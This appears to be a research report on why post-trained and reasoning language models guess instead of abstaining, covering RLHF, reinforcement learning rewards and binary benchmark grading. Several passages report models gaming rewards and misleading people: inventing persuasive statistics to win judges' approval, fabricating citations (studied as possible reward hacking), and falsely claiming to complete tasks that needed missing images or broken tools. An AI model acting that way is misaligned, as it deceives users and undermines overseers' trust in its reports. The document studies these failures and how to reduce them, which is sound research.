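The best-known evidence that post-training affects a model's confidence is that it made GPT-4 less well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy was less than 1 percentage point before post-training and about 7 points after.

This change is expected, because pretraining favours calibration but training on ratings does not. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model gets the highest average reward by giving that answer every time, so training pushes the answer's probability towards 100%.

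*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the training steps that the GPT-4 report combined. It compares the base model Mistral 7B with a fine-tuned version and a version that had both fine-tuning and DPO. It measures calibration over the meaning of answers, so different wordings of the same answer count together. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Across base models, size made little difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

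Poor calibration makes it harder for a model to abstain at the right times, because its probabilities no longer show clearly which answers are doubtful. It does not by itself raise the guess rate, since an overconfident model could still abstain often.

### Answers that persuade without being right

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes a model more correct or only more convincing. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer two-choice questions about long passages and defend its choices, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. One version used a reward model fitted to judgements of such arguments, and another used a general-purpose one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They then paid 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers. Each judge could see the passage and had a three-minute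 time limit.

Judges' approval rose by 6.0 points with the specialised reward and 9.4 points with the general one, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the specialised reward and from 47% to 70% with the general one. With the specialised reward, the judges' overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from random guessing.

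Before the reinforcement learning, the model already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant; afterwards its inventions were more persuasive. One judge agreed with a wrong answer because of its "statement and statistics", which included statistics the model had made up. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The likely cause is therefore the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

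The model could not abstain in this experiment, and the facts were in the passage. The results therefore show that human approval can reward convincing falsehoods, but not that it makes models guess more often on recall questions. The model is also small and old by current standards.

At least one newer model abstained more after preference training. Ai2 published OLMo 3 7B at each stage of post-training, and Becker and colleagues asked each version for biographies of the same 500 people. The fine-tuned version abstained on 9 people, the version after preference training (DPO) on 200, and the final version, after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, on 229. The supported share of claims rose from 31% to 46% and then 52%. Judging by these shares and the counts of supported claims, the final version made fewer than half as many unsupported claims as the fine-tuned one. On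 a broader set of 500 subjects, abstentions rose only from 7 to 29 and the supported share hardly changed.

Preference training can therefore push a model toward guessing or toward abstaining. The effect presumably depends on which answers are preferred, and a developer can teach a model to abstain by including appropriate abstentions among them.

### A study of invented citations

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to follow one kind of hallucination, the invented reference, through post-training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. An invented reference fits this definition because it looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

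The test has 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. Each field has three groups of 100 questions:

- well-known works, which a competent model should be able to cite
- obscure but real works, which other works have cited between 2 and 49 times
- works that do not exist, so that any citation offered for them is false

The main analysis covers 12 open-weight models from three families: two sizes of Tülu 3, which builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2. Each family includes the base model, a fine-tuned version, a version after DPO and the final release. Because the models in a family share their pretraining, they should contain information about roughly the same works.

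Every model answered every question with four different prompts, which produced 43,200 responses. One prompt was the bare question, one added a request for at least two academic citations, and one added a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than citing a wrong source. The last requested a long, detailed answer and did not mention sources. Naboulsi checked the citations against databases of papers and court cases, and a language model with web search reviewed every citation the databases did not confirm. A response counts as fabricated if it contains at least one false citation, and as honest if it contains no citations.

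For obscure but real works, the estimated share of fabricated responses rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions. Most of the rise had happened by the end of fine-tuning. Across the whole test, the odds of a fabricated response were 10 times the base models' odds after fine-tuning and 17 times after preference training (DPO). The last stage added nothing. Imitating sample answers seems to have been enough to cause most of the rise, because much of it should have come with preference training if rewards for pleasing raters were the cause. The sample answers may themselves reflect what people like to read, however.

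Changing the prompt gave the clearest result because it leaves the model unchanged. The figures below are estimates across all three groups of questions.

| | Bare question | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differed by 47.8 points, and the gap was similar in all three fields. Length does not account for the rise, although longer answers have more room for citations. When post-trained models were asked for a long answer with no mention of sources, about 45% of their responses included fabrications, 28 points lower than when they were asked for citations.

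Naboulsi later added three models, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B. The difference between base and post-trained models shrank to 41.5 points but remained clear. The fall in fabrication among base models did not replicate in Qwen's base model, which fabricated more when asked for citations, going from 48% to 72%, much as a post-trained model would. Naboulsi does not know why. The rise in fabrication after post-training holds across both sets of models.

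Naboulsi's main prediction was that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure but real works, where the incentive to invent a plausible reference is strongest. Instead, the increase was about as steep for well-known works. With 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the target size, so not finding one was weak evidence against the prediction. With 15 models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

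Naboulsi also tested whether a careless grader would reward the behaviour. A simple preference model, trained only on surface features such as the number of citations and how plausible the authors and journals looked, ranked the post-trained model's response above the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance. Such a grader therefore rewards the number of citations, and how realistic they look makes almost no difference.

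### Why the cause remains unproven

Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models behave as expected under the reward-hacking account, but ordinary obedience would produce the same pattern, because post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A model that has learned to comply with "give at least two citations" but cannot look any up will invent them, even if training never rewarded invention. The prompt asking for a long answer rules out length as the explanation, but not compliance.

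To separate the effect of scale from that of training incentives, a researcher would have to train copies of one model with different rewards, for instance by penalising false citations in one copy and ignoring them in another. Naboulsi instead compared models that other developers had already trained with rewards of their own choosing.

Both explanations trace the rise to post-training. Missing knowledge alone cannot explain it, because the base models lacked the same references and seldom invented them. If compliance is the cause, it might be enough to teach models that "I can't verify any sources" is an acceptable response to a request for citations, but if the reward is the cause, developers would also have to stop rewarding citations that no one has checked.

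The comparison with base models is also weakened by how rarely base models cite anything. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's responses contained a citation, compared with 76% for the final release, so at most about 5% of the base model's responses could have contained a fabricated one. When asked for sources, the three original base models mostly stopped citing, so their 0.8% fabrication rate reflects a failure to follow the instruction rather than greater accuracy.

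The scoring adds to the problem because one false citation makes a whole response count as fabricated. If each citation independently had a 40% chance of being false, 40% of responses with one citation would count as fabricated, and 78% of those with three. Some of the rise must therefore come from models citing more rather than citing less reliably. When Naboulsi adjusted the 15-model analysis for the number of citations, the odds ratio comparing base and post-trained models fell from 6.75 to 2.28. The adjustment cannot cleanly separate the two causes, because asking for citations makes the models cite more.

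The percentages are also less certain than the differences. In a check of 150 citations, the pipeline detected 78% of the false ones, and 20% of the citations it marked as false were real. Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels. The automated judge became more likely to mark citations as false partway through the work, though tests found no sign that this affected some stages of training more than others. The 47.8-point difference would be 33.5 points without a later correction for false citations that the databases had wrongly accepted.

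## Why some reasoning models gave more false answers than their predecessors

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which work through a question before answering. Both gave far more false answers about people than the older o1 did.

### What the PersonQA figures imply

This table shows results on PersonQA. OpenAI reported the accuracy and hallucination rates. The other two columns are calculated from those rates, assuming both are shares of all questions.

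| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstained | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

That is the more likely reading, but the system card describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers". If the hallucination rate is a share of attempted answers and accuracy is a share of all questions, the guess rates would be about 17% for o1, 71% for o3 and 52% for o4-mini. The increase is large on either reading and unlikely to be chance. Even if PersonQA had only 200 questions, the gap between 16% and 33% would be about four standard errors.

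o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions, up from 16% for o1, because it abstained much less often. If o3 had guessed only 30% of the time when it didn't know the answer, as o1 did, its higher accuracy would have cut false answers to about 12%.

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than o1 because smaller models know less, but that explains only a little of the increase in false answers. At o1's guess rate, o4-mini's lower accuracy would have raised false answers from o1's 16% to about 19%. The other 29 points of the increase come from o4-mini guessing more often.

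OpenAI noted that o3 makes "more claims overall", both true and false, and wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If o1 had attempted more questions, it might have got some of those 12 right too, so the gain in accuracy may overstate the gain in knowledge.

The effect was smaller on SimpleQA, where o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong, while o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong. o1 already attempted 91% of these questions, so a model that answered more often could add few guesses. Someone who looked only at SimpleQA might therefore have missed the problem.

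### How a reward for correct answers discourages abstaining

Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The training program gives the model a problem with a known answer, such as one from a mathematics competition.
2. The model writes several different attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
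3. A checker compares each final answer with the known one. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
4. The program compares each reward with what the model could expect to earn on that problem. It makes the words of better-than-expected attempts slightly more probable and those of the others slightly less probable.
5. The program repeats this over thousands of problems, and habits that tend to produce correct answers, such as checking a calculation, become more common.

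When answers are scored by checking them against a known answer instead of by human raters, persuasive writing adds nothing to the score, which removes one of the problems with human ratings. But "I don't know" never matches the known answer, so it always scores 0.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If the model attempts a problem with probability *a*, and an attempt is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is *a* × *p*. Whenever *p* is above zero, this is highest when the model always attempts an answer. If *p* is only 2%, a thousand attempts will still earn a total reward of about 20, whereas a thousand abstentions will earn nothing. Each time a lucky attempt succeeds, training makes everything in it more probable, including the decision to answer.

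If *p* is zero, every response earns 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The pressure to answer therefore comes from problems the model sometimes solves.

This shows that the reward never favours abstaining on the problems used in training. It would take experiments to show whether a model trained on algebra will also guess when asked for a stranger's birthday.

### One model, trained with and without unanswerable problems

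Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four small open-weight models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement finetuning. Two were base models and two were already assistants. The researchers trained them on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They told each model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, and measured how often it did so on questions that have no answer.

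On unanswerable word problems, the abstention rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8% after training. The other three models' rates also fell, and after training none of the four abstained on more than 16% of the questions in any of the three test sets. One set contained non-mathematical questions, such as where all aliens are located, and three of the four models abstained on fewer than 10% of them. Most of the models had rarely abstained before training, so the drops are often smaller in percentage points than the paper's headline figure of "more than 80%" suggests.

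Song and colleagues then trained more copies the same way, but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. In one of these problems, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, but the problem doesn't say where the list starts. After standard training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, but after training that included the unanswerable problems, it worked out that many answers were possible and replied that it did not know.

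| Abstentions on unanswerable word problems | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

The smallest model needed a training set with 30% unanswerable problems before it learned to abstain. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by 5 points or less, though it fell by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition questions. When half the training problems were unanswerable, some models lost more accuracy.

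This is close to the experiment that the study of invented citations lacked, because the copies share their pretraining and differ mainly in what was rewarded. It is strong evidence that reinforcement learning does not have to suppress abstention. That suppression depends on a training set in which answering always earns at least as much reward as abstaining.

The result is weaker evidence about how models handle facts they don't know. Answering "I don't know" to a solvable problem still earned a reward of 0, even if the model had no idea of the answer. The models learned to recognise defective questions, which is different from recognising sound questions they can't answer. Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions, such as those about aliens, rose from 1% to 94%, which Song and colleagues interpret as the model recognising the limits of its knowledge. But all the solvable test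 questions were mathematical, so the tests could not show whether the model had also become reluctant to answer ordinary factual questions.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test. It draws on 20 datasets for more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out necessary information. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog, stating the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A reply counts as an abstention if it asks for the weight or points out that it is missing. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

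Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants that other developers had built them from, so each pair shared a size and pretraining.

| | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by an average of 24 points while accuracy rose. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning models have had the most training. Model size had little effect on recall, which was 66% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

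However, both reasoning models in the table learned to reason by imitating worked solutions from other models, not through reinforcement learning. They may have copied a habit of answering that those models had learned from their own rewards, or they may have learned from the examples that a long chain of thought ends in an answer. The second possibility would be a fine-tuning effect, like the one that makes a model imitate confident answers to unfamiliar questions.

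Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of reinforcement learning directly by measuring Tülu 3 after each stage of its post-training. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lowered recall from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion one, far smaller drops than in the two pairs. It also changed accuracy by at most a point, so the training may have been too light to have much effect. OLMo 3 7B abstained slightly more often in biographies after its own reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, had a recall of 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, which does not write out a chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks can reduce abstention, but the size of the effect varies widely.

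*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Yin and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from Yin's count of false references, tests whether models abstain in another way, by declining to use a software tool when no suitable one is available. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems made models more likely to use tools wrongly, although the training involved no tools. Switching reasoning on with a prompt, without any new training, had the same effect, which suggests that the reasoning itself causes part of the problem. Preference training reduced these errors only by making the models less useful, a less encouraging result than that of Song and colleagues.

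Models often identify the problem in their chains of thought. Kirichenko and colleagues gave s1.1 a question about how fast the top of a ladder slides down a wall, with the ladder's length removed. The model wrote that the length was missing, then tried 5 metres and 6 metres, looking for a length that would produce one of the answer choices. In general, the reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their chains of thought than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. In these cases, at least, the model has a usable signal that it should not answer but fails to act on it.

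### What more reasoning does to the same model

A model has the same parameters at every effort setting, so any change in its answers between settings cannot come from more knowledge or different training.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how much 14 models reasoned before answering three sets of factual questions without search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. On 800 SimpleQA questions, going from low to high reasoning effort raised the share of questions answered wrongly by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy barely changed for most models. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

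By contrast, the error share fell by 4 percentage points for Grok-3 mini and by 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Here too, the cause was mostly a change in the models' willingness to answer. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer, it abstained rather than answering correctly.

Longer reasoning could encourage guessing because the model's own speculation becomes support for its answer. Zhao and colleagues describe a test in which gpt-oss-20b was asked when someone received recognition from AAAI, an association of AI researchers. At low reasoning effort, it gave no answer. At high effort, it began with "maybe in 2005", referred to checking a CV and a list on a website, neither of which it could access, and gave the wrong answer, 2005, with fair confidence.

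They also found that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. They describe this as the answer appearing earlier, but the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the answer probably appeared after more text. The more telling difference is that at high effort, the model wrote roughly twelve times as much text after first mentioning the wrong answer and kept returning to it.

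Reasoning cannot recover a fact that the model never learned. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this with information theory. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and the model holds *I* units of information about the right one, then however long it reasons,

probability of not answering correctly ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

For an unseen birthday, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since blind guesses fail 99.7% of the time, but it holds for any amount of reasoning. Abstentions count as failures, so the bound doesn't predict whether the model will guess or abstain.

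Extra reasoning is more useful when a model can search for information. On a set of hard research questions, GPT-5 mini with a search tool improved from 41% to 53% correct as its reasoning effort increased, and its error rate fell from 17% to 8%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised its error rate by more than 10 percentage points.

If reasoning always encouraged guessing, turning it off should reduce errors. Zhao and colleagues tested six models on SimpleQA, first with reasoning off and then with it set to low. The guess rates can be calculated from their accuracy and error figures.

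| | Accuracy, off → on | Error share, off → on | Guess rate, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% → 41% | 25% → 15% | 31% → 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% | 97% → 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 80% → 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% → 3% | 49% → 33% | 51% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% → 22% | 29% → 48% | 33% → 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% → 26% | 38% → 46% | 49% → 62% |

Four of the six models guessed less with reasoning on. Qwen3-8B is the clearest case, because reasoning didn't improve its accuracy but made it abstain on most of the questions it had been getting wrong. Perhaps a little reasoning helps a model abstain when it lacks the answer, while a lot makes it more likely to settle on an answer anyway. That fits GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which made fewer errors at low effort than with no reasoning, but more at high effort than at low. It doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Flash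 or Claude Sonnet 4, though the prompts for Claude differed between the two settings.

Longer chains of reasoning cause false answers in some models, independently of what those models know. The reward may also be a cause, since a model trained only on problems that have answers may learn that long reasoning should end in one. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models rewarded for efficient reasoning were better at abstaining when a task was underspecified, which suggests that the effects of reasoning length and reward are hard to separate.

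Newer models also seem to gain little factual accuracy from their highest settings. On the current AA-Omniscience test, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 68% accuracy on "max" and 67% on "xhigh", the next setting down.

### GPT-5 and later releases

In August 2025, four months after o3, OpenAI released GPT-5. Its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but OpenAI found that the share of the model's claims with a factual error was 65% lower than o3's on typical ChatGPT prompts with web search available.

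OpenAI also tested both models on two public sets of prompts that call for long answers. LongFact covers objects and concepts, and FActScore covers biographies of notable people. The system card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and its companion, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show the share of claims that were false.

| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
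| Concepts, no search | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Objects, no search | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| Biographies, no search | 24.2% | 3.7% |
| Concepts, with search | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Objects, with search | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Biographies, with search | 5.7% | 1.0% |

The biographies are the closest match to PersonQA, for which the system card's hallucination section gives no GPT-5 results. Nearly a quarter of o3's biographical claims were false without search, while for GPT-4o, the older model without a chain of thought, the share appears to have been below 7%. The weakness seen in April was therefore not limited to one test, and GPT-5 largely overcame it. OpenAI used o3 itself to check the claims, so if o3 tended to miss its own mistakes, the true improvement was larger. However, these rates do not count abstentions, and a model can lower them by leaving out doubtful details.

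There was much less progress on SimpleQA. GPT-5 got 55% of questions right and 40% wrong, while o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong when OpenAI retested it. Of the questions it didn't get right, GPT-5 answered 89% incorrectly and abstained on the rest, while o3 answered 100% incorrectly. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, however, abstained far more often than o4-mini.

OpenAI's account of how it changed GPT-5's training supports the incentive explanation. The system card states that reinforcement learning can teach a model to be overconfident, even when its own reasoning indicates uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5 tasks it could not complete, such as ones that required a broken web browser or referred to a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting this. On a test with the images removed, OpenAI classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive,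 compared with 9% of GPT-5's. With broken browsing tools, the figures were 61% and 11%.

This resembles Song and colleagues' remedy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports fewer wrong answers when abstaining earns a moderate reward. But OpenAI did not publish a version of GPT-5 trained without these tasks. It also trained the model to search better and to hallucinate less when answering from memory, so it is unknown how much any one change contributed.

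The improvement was smaller on questions that OpenAI had not focused its training on. On AbstentionBench, OpenAI measured a recall of 44% for o3 and 53% for GPT-5, while Kirichenko and colleagues had found 66% for o1. The two teams may have run the test differently, so the comparison with o1 is rough, but it suggests that GPT-5 recovered only part of the recall lost between o1 and o3.

Later releases have not improved steadily either. According to the news site Aigazine's report on the GPT-5.2 system card, 7.3% of GPT-5's responses had at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. The figure for GPT-5 had been 4.8% in August 2025, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts or the grading, and only the three newer figures are comparable. GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than its predecessor, as was GPT-6.2 Astra a year later in its guess rate on AA-Omniscience.

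## How tests and leaderboards reward guessing

Developers and customers compare finished models using public tests, most of which give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring helps hallucination persist because developers consult test scores at every stage, from choosing data and training methods to deciding which version to release.

The claim about scores is easy to prove with arithmetic, but it is much harder to establish what developers do in response.

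### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer:

1. An abstention is certain to score 0.
2. At least one of the plausible answers is correct, and there are finitely many of them. The model may not know which one is correct, but the probabilities it gives them must add up to at least 1.
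3. At least one answer must therefore have a probability above zero. If there are 365 candidates, the likeliest has a probability of at least 1/365.
4. The expected score for giving that answer equals its probability, so it is higher than the 0 for abstaining.

The proof does not depend on how the model works. OpenAI points out that the proof also covers models with a search tool, since guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing. It does not cover questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer. In one test of social bias, for example, the model reads about a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and is asked who probably planted the bomb. It gets the point for replying that it cannot tell.

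The proof shows that guessing raises a model's expected score, but not by how much. A model that guessed 1,000 birthdays it had never seen would score about 3 points and produce about 997 falsehoods. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing would score about 250 points. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* draws the same distinction, noting that a guess at an open question improves the score only if the model has some information about the answer. A developer could easily ignore 3 points in 1,000, so the pressure to guess should be strongest on multiple-choice tests and on questions where the model has partial information.

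### The break-even rule

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − L × (1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means that p must be greater than L × (1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives the break-even rule:

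answer only if p > L / (1 + L)

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Chance of being right must exceed | Expected score of an answer with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Examiners have long used such penalties on people. OpenAI lists India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, the competitions of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT. The old SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. With L at 0.25, the break-even point is 20%, which is the chance that a blind guess is right, so on average guessing neither helped nor hurt a student who knew nothing.

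A tester can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. A model should then answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the scoring for L = 3. Kalai and colleagues mostly use the reward version because they find it easier to understand.

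### Ten influential tests

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four prominent leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025, to find out how common binary grading is. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two each report a single test: SWE-bench (2,294 software problems from GitHub) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions).

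Nine of the ten tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to replies that do not help the user solve the problem, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to fair replies with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. A model might therefore still score higher by making something up. However, Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the instructions and did not run the test to see what scores abstentions receive.

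The ten tests were selected for prominence, not at random. HELM contains hundreds of tests, and some of those outside the ten accept "I don't know". Several of the ten barely test recall of facts. IFEval, for instance, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary of more than 300 words without commas, and two others consist of mathematics problems. The review is good evidence that influential tests seldom reward abstaining. But learning to attempt every algebra problem will lead a model to invent facts, such as birthdays, only if the habit carries over to factual questions. In some of the reinforcement learning experiments, the habit did carry over to unanswerable questions, though by very different amounts.

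Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares the confidence a model states with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this cannot replace counting falsehoods. A model that stated 0% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of zero if all its answers were wrong, even though it hallucinated on every question. If all its answers were right, it would never hallucinate but would have the worst possible calibration error.

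### GPT-5-mini with and without permission to abstain

Two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and its successor GPT-5-mini, show the problem most clearly. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the SimpleQA test, first with the questions alone and then with a statement that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. The guess rates below are calculated from the other figures.

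| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 99% |

On the bare questions, a leaderboard that ranked by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini by almost 5 points, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A tiny penalty for wrong answers would reverse this ranking. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L, so GPT-5-mini leads when L is more than about 0.08.

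When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. The two evidently have about the same amount of knowledge, and o4-mini led on the bare questions because it guessed more often. Tests such as AA-Omniscience lack this comparison because their accuracy scores leave out the answers that the more cautious model withheld.

Adding one instruction to the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's guess rate on short factual questions from 25% to 98%. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so ignorance cannot explain the difference. For this model, abstaining on such questions is a policy that an instruction can override.

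GPT-5-mini also abstained selectively. When it was given only the questions, about 43% of the answers it attempted were right. Telling it to guess added 61.7 attempts per 100 questions but only 5.8 correct answers, so about 9% of the extra answers were right. Abstaining on those questions made sense under any penalty for wrong answers above about a tenth of a point.

The experiment is less informative about whether an instruction can make a model more cautious. It showed that an instruction can make a cautious model guess, which is easy to ask of any chatbot. It did not show that an instruction can make o4-mini abstain, and a model that has never learned when to abstain might not be able to do so on request.

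### Stating the penalty in the question

OpenAI argues that adding more hallucination tests to the existing ones would achieve little. A single test could discourage chatbots from beginning replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word does not lower a model's score on other tests. But abstaining lowers the score on every test with binary grading, so a model that gains on one test that rewards caution loses on the many that penalize it. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the leading tests to change.

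One proposal is to use open rubrics, which state in the question how errors and abstentions will be scored. A question might end with a note that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With a closed rubric, the model sees only the question, even if the tester later subtracts points for errors.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question has two advantages. First, the right penalty depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, while inventing the capacity limit of a lift could be dangerous, and developers will not agree on one hidden penalty that suits both. Even an arbitrary penalty is fair if it is stated, because every model can adjust to it. Second, a hidden penalty forces a developer to choose one level of caution for every test. A model tuned for a penalty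 of 9 will do badly where errors carry no penalty, and vice versa. If each question states its penalty, a single model can do best at every penalty level.

OpenAI calls the desired behaviour "behavioural calibration". At any stated confidence threshold, the model answers if it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. A tester can check this by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage or adding up the probabilities of every wording of the same fact.

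Open rubrics also suit tests unrelated to trivia. OpenAI suggests adding them to SWE-bench, where a model that reports it cannot fix a bug currently scores the same as one that submits a broken fix. Reporting the failure is usually more useful to a programmer, who would otherwise have to find the fault.

### A safety check that lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues tested whether the rubric would affect a developer's decision to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method was a simple consistency check, which relies on the fact that invented answers tend to vary. A model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

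The table shows the average score per question for four leading models from late 2025 on all the SimpleQA questions. Each cell gives the score without the check, then with it.

| | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
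| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

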